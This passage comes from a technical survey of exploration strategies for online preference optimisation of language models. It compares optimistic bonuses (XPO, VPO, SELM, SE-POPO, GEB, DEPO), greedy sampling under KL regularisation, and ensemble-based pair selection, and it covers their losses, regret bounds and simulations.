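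The experiments used one pair and four opponents for each prompt, which makes at most eight comparisons, and trained without a store of earlier pairs. With 20,000 prompts, a round then takes at most 160,000 comparisons, and the number doesn't grow from one round to the next.

The appendix simplifies the search for an explorer in several stages. An algebraic identity first turns the ratio into a difference, with the past disagreement as a penalty. Nan and colleagues replace this penalty with a simpler KL term. Next, they stop searching for the alternative policy and use the previous policy, πₜ₋₁, in its place. Finally, they add a penalty of strength b to keep the explorer close to πₜ₋₁. The explorer π̃ now maximises

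average of log(πₜ(y)/πₜ₋₁(y)) over its responses − b·KL(π̃‖πₜ₋₁).

This problem has the same form as the reward-based objective behind DPO, so its solution is

π̃(y) ∝ πₜ₋₁(y) · (πₜ(y)/πₜ₋₁(y))^(1/b).

The explorer is the updated policy if b = 1, and it goes further in the direction of the latest update if b is smaller. In the first example, where C's share rises from 1% to 1.14%, an explorer with b = 0.1 gives C 3.8% of the time. DENPO approximates this solution by relabeling existing pairs according to the policies' log-probabilities and training on them with a DPO-type loss, so the explorer needs no new verdicts.

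The new objective favours responses that the latest update has made more likely. This is a reasonable way to test the update, because if the learner has mistakenly made a bad response more likely, the explorer will produce it more often and the judge can reject it. But a response may be uncertain because no update has affected it. If the learner has never sampled C and the update leaves C's odds unchanged, the objective does not encourage the explorer to try it. The full ratio would give C a high score, because another policy could differ on C and still be consistent with the stored pairs.

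DENPO therefore no longer guarantees that no rival is more uncertain than the explorer, so the regret theorem doesn't apply. It also uses much larger steps than the theorem, which requires η = 0.005 at β = 0.0025. The smallest η that Nan and colleagues tried was about 133. They made only one training pass through each batch, so the policy probably moved much less than a full step of that size, but the convergence proof doesn't cover these settings. DENPO also still has to train a second model in every round, which optimistic methods avoid by building exploration into the main policy's objective.

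## The case for adding optimism to the policy's own objective

Building exploration into the main policy's loss applies an old rule in reinforcement learning, *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, under which the learner acts as if the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data were true. The learner then either earns a high reward or gathers evidence that the hypothesis is wrong. The main methods of this kind assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a reward to be optimistic about.

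### From the DPO loss to an optimistic one

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add a single term to the DPO loss. Their algorithm, XPO, makes one comparison per round. It draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy, asks for a verdict, and computes the next policy by minimising

XPO loss = DPO loss + α·Σ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ),

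where both parts cover all rounds so far and α sets the strength of the optimism. The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy gave.

The term contains no estimate of uncertainty, so its connection to optimism isn't obvious. It follows from the formula behind DPO. Let π be the best policy for a reward R, and let V be its regularised value on one prompt, meaning its average reward minus the KL penalty. Every response y then satisfies

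V = R(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

Because this holds for each response, it also holds on average over responses from π₀. Verdicts reveal only differences in reward, so the learner can set the average reward of the reference policy's responses to zero. That leaves

V = −β·(average of log π(y|x) over reference responses) + a constant.

A policy that assigns lower probability to reference responses implies a reward function with a higher attainable value. Among policies that fit the preference judgments about equally well, XPO selects the one for which this value is highest.

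### How the bonus changes the sampled pair

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and C. The reference policy gives A 99.9% of the time and C 0.1%. C's true reward is higher by 1, so C beats A in 73% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives C 96% of the time.

Online DPO samples passively, drawing both responses from the current policy, which starts as π₀. About 99.8% of its pairs compare A with A. The DPO loss on such a pair is log 2 for every policy, so the policy learns nothing from it.

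XPO will probably start with an A–A pair too, but then the bonus decides the next policy, because the DPO part of the loss is flat. If the policy class allows reward gaps of up to 2 in either direction, the loss is lowest when C's implied lead is 2, and the new policy gives C almost every time. The reference policy supplies A, so the informative pair now appears on 99.9% of prompts instead of 0.2%.

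The verdicts soon outweigh the bonus. With α = 0.001 and 73 wins for C in 100 comparisons, the fitted lead is 1.04, compared with 0.99 from the verdicts alone. If C instead loses its first comparison, the policy returns to A. But the bonus gains another term each round. After about 150 rounds without further evidence, it outweighs that one verdict, and the policy tries C again.

This example assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss. Gradient descent would have difficulty finding it, because the slope of log π(A) with respect to the log-odds of C is −π(C), which is −0.001 at the start. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the loss non-convex, and they expect it to become harder to minimise as β approaches zero.

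### XPO's guarantee

When the KL penalty is weak, the best policy may often give responses that the reference policy π₀ almost never gives. If C's lead is 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy gives C half the time even when π₀ gives it only once in 22,000 responses. With β = 0.05, the same is true even when π₀ gives C only once in 485 million. Xie and colleagues use a two-response problem of this type to prove that, with constant probability, online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best regularised value for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01 but only 6 when β is 0.05, so the result matters only when the KL weight β is small.

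XPO avoids this exponential dependence on 1/β. With high probability, the best policy from T rounds falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

(V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²T / T).

R_max is the range of the rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The theorem assumes that the class contains the optimal policy and that no log-ratio to the reference policy exceeds V_max/β in absolute value. The *coverability coefficient* C is the smallest number for which a single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. In the two-response example, C is at most 2, because a distribution that gives each response probability 1/2 is enough, while the ratio of a policy's probability to the reference policy's can be as high as 1,000. For long texts, however, C can be enormous, as large as ENPO's coverage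 coefficient.

The proof explains why XPO takes one response from each policy. It splits the shortfall of π into two parts:

- β times the extra log-probability that π gives to reference responses, compared with the optimal policy,
- the error in π's implied reward gap between its own responses and reference responses.

The bonus reduces the first part, and the verdicts reduce the second because each comparison measures that gap. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can make exploration fail when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

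### The bonuses in VPO and SELM

Two other methods appeared at almost the same time. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start with the reward model. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function that minimises the ordinary fitting loss minus α times the best regularised value attainable under that reward. To remove the unknown constant in the rewards, it sets the average reward to zero under a fixed *calibration policy*. The same algebra as before gives

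VPO loss = DPO loss + αβ·(average of log π(y|x) over the calibration policy).

If the calibration policy is π₀, VPO's bonus is the same as XPO's except for its scaling. With another calibration policy, VPO pushes the learned policy away from that policy's responses instead. Cen and colleagues also reverse the bonus's sign to get a cautious method for fixed datasets, which favors reward functions under which the highest achievable reward is lower.

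VPO draws both responses from the current policy. For linear rewards, its regret grows as √T, but the bound contains the factor e^(2C + C/β), where C now limits the length of the reward's weight vector. If C is 1 and β is 0.1, the factor is about 163,000. In a simulated problem with ten responses and β = 1, VPO had slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. Setting β to 1 makes the penalty strong relative to rewards between 0 and 1, so the simulation doesn't test small values of β, where exploration should matter most.

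Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, add the highest reward any response could have to the reward model's objective. After they subtract the reference policy's average reward and include the KL penalty, their method, SELM, has the same bonus as XPO. Its training procedure is different. For each prompt, SELM generates one new response, ranks it with two from an existing dataset, and trains on the best and worst of the three. The trained model becomes the new reference policy after every round, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but the total distance from the starting model can keep growing.

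SELM's bonus applies to the newly generated response regardless of its rank. If that response is the best of the three, the DPO loss favours it over the worst one while the bonus lowers its probability. Zhang and colleagues also argue that SELM reduces DPO's tendency to favour unseen responses indiscriminately, because the bonus acts most strongly on responses with low implied rewards. But DPO already tends to lower the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses, and the bonus lowers it further.

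### Bonuses and pairs that do not match

In the two-response example, the way VPO chooses pairs can keep its bonus from working. Suppose VPO calibrates on π₀ and its first pair is A–A. The bonus then makes the policy give C almost every time. Both responses come from this policy, so nearly every later pair is C–C, and only about one prompt in 240,000 produces an A–C pair. If C is the worse response, the policy can keep giving it for a very long time because C is almost never compared with A.

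Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove a version of this failure with three responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the calibration policy gives the best one more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't contain the best response. VPO's uncertainty is then greatest about how the other two compare with the best one, so its bonus favours those two and the next comparisons are between them. Comparing them with each other doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

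With probability at least 16%, the policy's shortfall stays at ½ or more in every round from the second up to round ½·e^(r/β), where r is the largest reward the learner considers possible. For r = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Regret grows linearly over this period. This is compatible with VPO's √T bound, which also has an exponential factor in 1/β.

Comparing the policy with the reference policy, as XPO does, fixes the problem in this example but may produce comparisons whose outcomes are nearly certain. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible response. Two rare responses are better by 10 and 8 units of reward, so they beat it with probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.9997. The learner needs an enormous number of comparisons with the terrible response to tell the two good ones apart. The proof gives only a 1/64 probability that the shortfall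 stays above 0.01, so this result is much weaker than the one for VPO.

Li and Yan recalibrate in every round. Their reward objective is

fitting loss − α·[best regularised value under R − average reward of the current policy],

and each comparison takes one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy. In the two-response example, the previous policy gives A and the new one gives C, so the verdict bears directly on the gap that made C attractive. As the policies improve, the learner also stops wasting comparisons on a terrible opponent.

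Under additional conditions on how far the reference policy departs from human preferences, the regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is about T^0.52 for β = 0.1, and has no exponential factor. However, the theory treats each response as a separate option and ignores prompts. One term of the bound is also proportional to the square of the number of responses. With 1,000 responses, that term alone allows an average regret as large as the whole reward range until T reaches about 10¹².

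### Large reward gaps

XPO's factor e^(2R_max) reflects how hard it is to estimate large reward gaps from preference comparisons. For R_max = 5, the factor is about 22,000, and the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with its square. Xie and colleagues describe exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that a learner can avoid it. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, is optimistic about win rates instead of rewards. It draws the first response y from the current policy and the second, y′, from a *sampler*, a policy that stays fixed for many rounds. Its loss is

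DPO loss − α·average of σ(β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − β·log(π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x))).

The sigmoid is the win rate against the sampler that the policy's implied reward predicts. Raising an implied lead from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007 to this bonus, so the learner gains little from very large implied rewards.

After a fixed number of rounds, the policy learned so far becomes the new sampler. Even a poor sampler is useful at first, because a policy that beats it most of the time must have a reward higher by some constant amount. After roughly R_max stages, the sampler is good enough that the policy is only slightly better, and in that range win rates translate into rewards without the exponential loss. The resulting bound on the number of comparisons contains R_max⁷. For R_max = 5, this is about 78,000, while the square of XPO's factor is 485 million. The two bounds contain different constants and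 measure different things, so this ratio doesn't predict how much SE-POPO would reduce the number of comparisons needed. SE-POPO's theorem concerns reward without the KL penalty, and it requires β to fall faster than 1/√T.

The full bonus requires fresh responses during each update, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. The version they trained uses only the sampler's response:

DPO loss − α·average of σ(−β·log(π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x))).

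Like XPO's bonus, this one lowers the probability of responses the learner has already drawn, but its effect fades. With β = 0.1, once the log-ratio has fallen to −50, its pull on the log-probability is less than 3% of its initial strength. XPO's pull on a reference response's log-probability never fades. Chen and colleagues note that both bonuses encourage longer responses because they reward lower log-probabilities. They suspect that the full version would encourage length less, because its first log-ratio has the opposite effect.

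### Rare responses and uncertain responses

A bonus that uses the value of a reward function needs some way to fix the reward's unknown constant. Otherwise, the learner can increase the value by adding the same amount to every reward, which changes neither the predicted verdicts nor the policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that adding the best regularised value as a bonus without fixing the constant leaves the trained policy unchanged under a KL penalty. With several other divergences in place of KL, the same bonus pulls the policy towards the reference policy.

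Li and colleagues present this as a failure of the theory behind earlier bonuses, which seems too strong. VPO sets the average reward to zero under its calibration policy, and SELM subtracts the reference policy's average reward, so the constant cancels in both. They agree that the bonuses used in practice by XPO, SELM, VPO and SE-POPO push the policy away from common reference responses, and they include all four as special cases of a wider family. With a KL penalty, this *General Exploratory Bonus* (GEB) gives

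GEB loss = DPO loss − κ·average of u over reference responses,

where κ sets the strength of the bonus. In its simplest form, u is any function that stays above 1 and falls as the policy's probability of the response rises. Choosing u = 1 − log π gives XPO's bonus. Li and colleagues also test u = 2 − π and u = 1/π, among others. For a response with probability e^(−300), the first is almost constant and the second is astronomically large, so applying either to whole texts would require rescaling. They compute the bonus only on rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones.

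The GEB paper calls a bonus optimistic if it favours a response more strongly when past policies rarely gave it. In practice, the paper uses the reference policy in place of the past policies. Training with GEB led to more responses that the reference policy would rarely give, but the variety of wording hardly changed. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2% with the DPO baseline and at most 84.5% with GEB.

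Rarity under the reference policy is also a poor measure of uncertainty in later rounds. After 1,000 comparisons between C and A, the learner has a good estimate of C's reward, but C is as rare under π₀ as before, so these bonuses still favour it. The DPO loss has to outweigh the bonuses as evidence accumulates.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead calculate the bonus from past comparisons. Their method, DEPO, gives each response a feature vector and uses the matrix V from the linear uncertainty formula. For a pair with feature difference z, the bonus is b = γ·√(zᵀV⁻¹z), and the loss becomes

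DPO loss − α·average of σ(β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − β·log(π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x)) + b).

In the earlier example with V = diag(101, 2), the uncertainty was 0.10 along the familiar feature and 0.71 along the unfamiliar one. With γ = 2 and an even match, the sigmoid is 0.55 for the familiar direction and 0.80 for the unfamiliar one, so the policy gains by giving the unfamiliar response. This advantage disappears after a hundred more comparisons along the unfamiliar feature.

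The features are averages of a frozen language model's last-layer activations, compressed by a fixed random projection, so the bonus takes little compute. But the version that Zhang and colleagues trained encourages much less exploration. It sums only over recorded pairs and replaces the two log-ratios with that of the sampler's response alone. On a recorded pair, b is a fixed number, so it changes only how strongly the loss acts on a response already in the data. A response that the learner has never drawn has no term of its own. As published, this term also raises the probability of the sampler's responses, while SE-POPO's lowers it. It may keep the policy from abandoning a poorly tested response too early, one of DEPO's stated aims, but it doesn't steer the policy toward new ones. The practical formula also rescales γ to keep the typical bonus constant, so it doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

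DEPO's regret theorem assumes that rewards are linear and that the pairs in every round cover all feature directions to some minimum degree. The second assumption already includes much of the coverage that exploration is supposed to provide.

### From a reward to a game

The optimistic objective does not carry over to preferences that can't be reduced to a reward. VPO's objective favours the reward function under which the best policy has the highest value. The direct equivalent would favour the preference function whose game has the highest value, but the regularised game has a value of one half for every preference function, so the bonus would be constant. Nan and colleagues make a related point about XPO's proof, which relies on having a single objective to maximise.

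The second problem is which comparisons the learner needs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing every response with one fixed opponent is enough in principle, because the reward gaps to that opponent determine all the other gaps. For ten responses, nine gaps determine the preferences for all 45 pairs. With general preferences, the result for any of the 45 pairs may differ from what the other pairs suggest.

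Suppose the reference policy in the A–B–C cycle almost always gives A. XPO compares B and C with A and learns both results correctly, but then wrongly infers that C beats B and settles on C. Later pairs nearly always compare C with A, so the learner hardly ever sees B, which beats C. More optimism about C's reward would not help, because the missing information is about B.

Optimism makes sense again once the opponent is fixed, because each response then has a single win rate against that opponent. SE-POPO's bonus could therefore use a general preference model to predict wins against its sampler. Its staged improvement would no longer work, because replacing the sampler with each new winner can bring back the cycle of best responses. Chen and colleagues leave general preference models to future work.

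Some of these techniques still work. In ENPO, the learner still trains the policy directly on pairs, but the likelihood term has the opposite sign and a separate explorer searches. Li and Yan's lesson that the choice of pair should target the uncertainty also applies. If it is uncertain how a rival performs against the main policy, the learner should compare the two directly.

DEPO's covariance bonus needs the least change to work with general preferences, because the linear uncertainty formula also applies to the bilinear preference model, though with many more directions to cover. But an uncertain response doesn't necessarily belong in the Nash policy, so adding the bonus to the main policy's objective could make that policy worse even while it improves the data.

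## The case for greedy sampling under regularisation

Wu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty makes exploring policies and optimism bonuses unnecessary. Both methods assume that a learner that relies only on its fitted model won't collect the comparisons it needs. In *greedy sampling*, the learner does rely only on the fitted model, without seeking out uncertain responses or giving them a bonus. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that the regret of greedy sampling grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, for general preferences as well as for the Bradley–Terry model.

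### One round of greedy sampling

The main policy starts as the reference policy π₀. In each round, the learner draws a prompt, samples one response from the main policy and one from π₀, and asks the oracle which it prefers. It then refits P̂ by maximum likelihood to all the preferences collected so far, and the Nash policy of the fitted game becomes the next main policy. For general preferences, the learner still has to solve a game in every round, but it doesn't have to estimate its uncertainty. The Bradley–Terry version instead fits a reward and uses the optimal policy for that reward, so it is essentially XPO without the bonus.

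In the A–B–C cycle, the learner that has seen no A–C comparisons gives A 94% of the time, B 5% and C 1%. Two draws from this policy compare A with C on about 2% of prompts. If the second response comes from a uniform reference policy instead, the share rises to about 32%. An exploring policy aimed at C would reach 94%, but 32% is enough here. In 1,000 comparisons, the learner sees about 320 A–C pairs, C wins about 250 of them, and the next fit corrects the error.

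### Why reference samples cover every candidate

The example works because the reference policy gives C often. The general argument relies on a limit to how far a Nash policy can move from π₀. The Nash policy π of the regularised game satisfies

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the formula behind DPO with a win rate in place of the reward. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the exponential lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z(x) is the average of that exponential over the reference policy's responses, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

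exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

The argument depends only on the range of P, so the limit applies to the Nash policy of any fitted model and to the best reply to any opponent.

With β = 0.5, the upper limit is 7.4. A response that π₀ gives one time in a thousand can therefore make up at most 0.74% of the responses from the true Nash policy or its worst-case rival. Reference samples may miss this response for a while, but a mistake about it does little harm until then. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, which is too loose to constrain a response this rare.

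### From an error to a squared error

The penalty also reduces the loss from small estimation errors. Suppose two responses each win half their contests against a fixed opponent, π₀ gives them equally often, and β = 1. The best policy is an even split. A learner that overrates one response's win rate by 0.2 gives that response 55% of the time and loses 0.005 in regularised score. If the error is 0.1, the learner gives the response 52.5% of the time and loses 0.0012, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Without the penalty, the learner would always give whichever response looked better, and its loss could be as large as the error.

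A short calculation shows that this also happens in the game. Let π be the main policy, π′ its worst-case rival, and

S = KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π).

Because π is the best reply to itself under P̂, and π′ is the best reply to π under the true preferences, the error in the predicted win rate of π against π′ equals β·S, where S = KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π). The dual gap is β·KL(π‖π′), so it can't exceed that error.

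The error is also limited from the other side because, as in the argument for BENPO, P̂ can be wrong about the contest only to the extent that π′ differs from π. Let E² be the mean squared error of P̂ on pairs with one response from π and the other from π₀. Since neither policy gives any response more than exp(1/β) times as often as π₀ does, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

β·S ≤ E·√(exp(1/β)·S).

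Solving for S shows that

dual gap ≤ exp(1/β)·E²/β.

Greedy sampling collects the kind of pairs that define E², so the preference labels on those pairs directly reduce E², which bounds the dual gap.

In a longer proof, Wu and colleagues hold the opponent fixed at the worst-case rival, so that each response has a single win rate and the problem resembles one with rewards. A policy that is optimal for the wrong win rates then loses at most 1/β times their mean squared error. Part of this error comes from P̂ being wrong, and part from the learner having optimised against a different opponent from the one it faces. Bounding the second part requires applying the ratio limit several times, each of which adds another factor of exp(1/β).

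As with BENPO, bounding the dual gap by the squared error removes the √T factor from the regret. For example, if the error in round t is 1/√t, the errors over 10,000 rounds add up to about 199, but their squares add up to 9.8.

### The theorem and its constants

The theorem assumes that the true preference function is one of N candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T rounds is then at most a constant times

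exp(1/β)·d·log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder coefficient for individual responses. The bound grows as slowly with T as BENPO's, which contains 1/β in place of the exponential.

The proof does not quite reach the stated factor. Its last line contains

(4/β)·exp(3/β)·(4·exp(6/β)/β² + 1),

which grows like exp(9/β), and Lee and colleagues quote the result in that form. At β = 1, the expression is about 130,000, while exp(1/β) is 2.7. The shorter calculation above suggests that the smaller exponent is right, apart from an extra factor of 1/β. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether any exponential dependence is necessary.

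In the Bradley–Terry version, the factor is exp(2/β)/β, and the rewards must lie between 0 and 1. No response can then beat another with probability above 0.73, which rules out cases like Li and Yan's example of a terrible reference response.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the fitted model is sufficient when the dataset is fixed. The number of comparisons needed for a dual gap of ε grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for Ye and colleagues' cautious algorithm. The dataset now only has to cover pairs of responses from π₀, and the coverage coefficient is 1 if the developer draws every pair from π₀. In that case, with β = 1, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 16 million comparisons for a gap of 0.1 and 160 million for a gap of 0.01. The developer could collect them all in one batch, so repeated rounds aren't essential in this theory either.

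### The simulation

To test the online result, Wu and colleagues simulated a problem with six fixed responses and random prompts, each a vector of five numbers. They set β to 1 and averaged five runs. The regret curve for greedy sampling was similar in shape to those of the optimistic methods but slightly higher, which they attribute to the larger constant in its bound.

At β = 1 the reference policy covers every candidate to within a factor of 2.7, so deliberate exploration can add little. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 0.5 and β = 0.33, where the factors are 7.4 and 20, but it was not compared with any rival method at those settings. Nan and colleagues' language-model experiments used KL weights more than a hundred times smaller.

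For general preferences, the baseline for greedy sampling was Ye and colleagues' tournament with one or three candidates, because the policy that maximises the information ratio was too hard to compute. With one candidate, the tournament presumably amounts to a second ordinary draw from the main policy.

The preferences were also close to ties. Wu and colleagues drew the model's parameters, the prompts and the responses uniformly between 0 and 1, which by a rough calculation gives most win probabilities between 0.47 and 0.53. With β = 1, the Nash policy is then nearly identical to π₀, so no method has much to learn.

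The Bradley–Terry half of the simulation is a better test. The same recipe gives typical reward gaps of about 1, and the competing method used a real uncertainty bonus computed from the linear features, at two strengths. Greedy sampling's regret again grew at a similar rate and was slightly higher. This is reasonable evidence that a strong penalty makes an optimism bonus nearly redundant when preferences come from a reward. The simulation provides almost no evidence for strongly cyclic preferences or a weak penalty.

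### The squared error without KL

The ratio limit depends on the exponential form that the best policy takes under a KL penalty but not under other penalties. Lee and colleagues ask whether this makes logarithmic regret specific to KL. They study the bilinear preference model, in which a skew-symmetric matrix gives the score of each pair, and allow any *strongly convex* regulariser, one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic function. KL divergence and Shannon entropy are both examples.

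Let e² be the average squared length of Mφ, where M is the error in the fitted matrix and φ is the feature vector of a response from the main policy. The proof has the same two steps as Nan and colleagues' argument for BENPO. If the worst-case rival is at distance D, skew-symmetry limits the dual gap to e·D/4, plus a term of order e² from the curve of the logistic function. Strong convexity, without any special property of KL, makes the gap at least proportional to D². With a KL penalty, combining the two inequalities gives

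dual gap ≤ ¼·(1/(2β) + 1)·e².

At β = 0.1 the right-hand side is 1.5·e². The bound holds however the learner estimated the matrix. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound that is proportional to e and doesn't depend on β. This bound remains valid as the penalty disappears, whereas the exponential bound for greedy sampling becomes infinite.

### The price of coverage

This result has no exponential factor, but e is harder to reduce than E. The term e measures how well the learner can predict contests between the main policy's responses and opponents in every feature direction, including directions that the reference policy rarely produces. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the learner has a *coverage policy* ρ, whose responses vary in all of these directions. They assume that the average squared component of ρ's feature vectors along any direction is at least c. If there are k features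 and no feature vector is longer than 1, c is at most 1/k.

Lee and colleagues' version of greedy sampling takes the first response from the main policy and the second from ρ. Half of each pair still provides exploration, because ρ is chosen for its variety, but ρ stays the same whatever the verdicts are. They suggest that developers could approximate ρ by sampling from several language models or at several temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). Such a mixture might still miss a direction that matters, because responses with varied wording don't necessarily have varied features.

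Ignoring constants, the regret is at most the smaller of

(k⁴/(β·c))·(log T)² and k²·√(T/c)·log T.

To prove this, Lee and colleagues first use coverage to relate the error in every direction to the pairs that the learner might draw. The usual linear-algebra argument bounds the total uncertainty only for the pairs the learner actually draws, so they then use a concentration inequality to show that this total stays close to the total for the pairs it might draw.

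The bounds are useful mainly for showing the growth rate in T. With 100 features, c = 0.01 and β = 0.1, neither guarantees an average dual gap below one half until T reaches tens of trillions. One reason is that the analysis treats every entry of the matrix as unknown and does not use its low rank.

### Explore first, then commit

Another algorithm, *explore-then-commit*, also uses the low rank. The learner draws both responses from ρ for the first T₀ rounds. It then fits the matrix with a penalty that favours low rank, computes the Nash policy once and uses it for all remaining rounds. This resembles training on a fixed dataset, except that the developer has designed the dataset to cover every direction.

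The squared-error bound determines how long the first stage should last. After T₀ comparisons, the squared error is proportional to 1/T₀, so the remaining rounds add about T/T₀ to the total regret, and exploration adds about T₀. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at T₀ = √T. If the dual gap were proportional to the error itself, the later rounds would add about T/√T₀ and the best choice would be T₀ = T^(2/3), the usual rate for this type of algorithm. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the first stage needs 1,000 comparisons instead of 10,000.

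For a matrix of rank 2r, the regret is of order √(r·T/β)/c², apart from a logarithmic factor. This depends on the number of features, k, through c, which cannot exceed 1/k, although Lee and colleagues describe it as free of explicit polynomial dependence on k. With 100 features, 1/c² is at least 10,000, and the theorem requires T to exceed roughly k·r/c⁴, which is at least 10 billion. Explore-then-commit depends less heavily on the number of features than greedy sampling does, but its regret grows faster with T, so greedy sampling has the better bound in a long enough run.

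### Two alternatives for other divergences

*f-divergences* are penalties that average a convex function f of the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the reference policy's responses. KL divergence is the case f(x) = x·log x. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, by the researchers who proved the greedy-sampling theorem, studies these penalties under the Bradley–Terry model. It analyses two other ways of sampling and does not extend the theorem.

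The first is optimistic. The learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to the fitted reward, draws one response from the resulting policy and the other from the previous round's policy, and refits. Its regret is of order

(c_f/β)·d·log(NT/δ),

where c_f is the largest value of 1/(x·f″(x)) over the ratios x that the candidate policies can reach. For KL, c_f is 1, so the optimistic learner avoids the exponential factor in the bound for greedy sampling, although it has to compute the bonus. Adding (x − 1)² to the KL function brings c_f below 1. For forward KL, which reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence, c_f is the largest ratio itself and may be enormous.

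The second scheme doesn't estimate uncertainty. It favours responses whose probabilities would change most if the fitted reward were slightly wrong, which it identifies from the derivative of the formula for the best policy. On some prompts, the learner draws both responses from this sensitivity-based policy. On the others, it tilts that policy towards high fitted rewards for one response and low ones for the other, in case the estimate is badly wrong. Under KL, the sensitivity-based policy is the main policy, and the tilted pairs make up between 50% and 56% of the data when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The shortfall in regularised reward falls as 1/T, but the proof applies only in the limit of large T and gives no threshold for T.

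*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* compares both schemes with greedy and uniform sampling in a linear simulation with ten responses and two penalties other than KL. The derivative-based scheme performed best, and greedy sampling was competitive. The paper attributes greedy sampling's performance to the randomness of regularised policies, which still sample responses that the fitted reward ranks low.

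## The case for choosing informative pairs by model disagreement

Greedy sampling relies on the policy's randomness to produce useful comparisons. A learner can use that randomness selectively by generating many responses to each prompt and sending only two of them to the judge. The extra responses take more computation but no more verdicts, and the learner needs no separate exploring policy because all the exploration comes from choosing the pair.

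In the A–B–C cycle, the misinformed main policy produces C 1% of the time, so two ordinary draws pair A with C on about 2% of prompts. Sixteen draws include at least one C on 15% of prompts, and 100 draws on 63%. A learner that could recognise A–C as the informative pair could therefore query it far more often without changing its policy. It still couldn't query responses missing from the candidates. If the policy produced C once in a million responses, 16 draws would almost never include it.

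### Disagreement and noise

The learner can find useful pairs by training an *ensemble*, a set of models that all fit the recorded verdicts, and checking where their predictions differ. Suppose three models predict that the first response in one pair wins with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, while all three predict 0.5 for another pair. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, but only the pair with differing predictions is worth querying.

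The learner starts with equal weights on the three members. If the first response wins, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, and the average prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The verdict provides about 0.35 bits of information about which member is right. When all three members predict 0.5, neither verdict changes the weights or the average prediction.

*Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty that more data can remove. The remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the judge's verdicts, which persists even when the learner knows the preference probability exactly. A learner that queried pairs with predictions near 0.5 would confuse the two and collect many verdicts on ties.

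A standard accuracy test scores one verdict at a time, so it can't show whether an ensemble separates them, but a test of joint predictions about several verdicts on the same pair can. In the example, the members that disagree imply a 71% chance that two verdicts on the pair will match, compared with 50% for the members that agree. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, ran a test of this kind by repeatedly sampling from two queries and scoring the joint prediction. Their ensemble did much better than a single reward model, although the two were about equally good at predicting individual verdicts.

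### Epistemic neural networks

An *epistemic neural network* takes an extra input z, called the epistemic index, and returns a different plausible reward for each value of z. An ensemble is a simple example, where z selects the member to use. Dwaracherla and colleagues used an ensemble of ten small networks, which all took as input the final-layer features of the same frozen language model, Google's Gemini Nano. Larger ensembles performed only marginally better.

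The ensemble members need to differ on responses the data don't cover, but training on the same verdicts tends to make them alike. Dwaracherla and colleagues start each member from different random weights and penalise it for moving away from them. Training on the verdicts outweighs this penalty for familiar responses, while predictions about unfamiliar ones keep some of their initial variety. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) instead give each member a fixed random network and add a second network that learns to correct it.

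Ensembles of small output networks can estimate uncertainty with much less computation than training many complete models. Li and colleagues object that explicit uncertainty estimates, including those from epistemic networks, generally require too much computation for large language models. That objection is fair for ensembles of complete models, but Asghari and colleagues' 100-member ensemble adds less than 5% to the parameters of a nine-billion-parameter model. The large network processes each of 16 candidate responses once, the small networks compute 1,600 rewards, and subtraction then gives every member's prediction for all 120 pairs. Generating the candidates probably takes much more computation than scoring them.

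The drawback of this saving is that all members share the same features. If those features fail to distinguish a correct proof from a plausible but wrong one, every member is likely to make the same mistake, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be low.

### Rules for choosing the pair

The *largest-variance rule*, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax, chooses the pair of candidates whose predicted win probability varies most across the ensemble:

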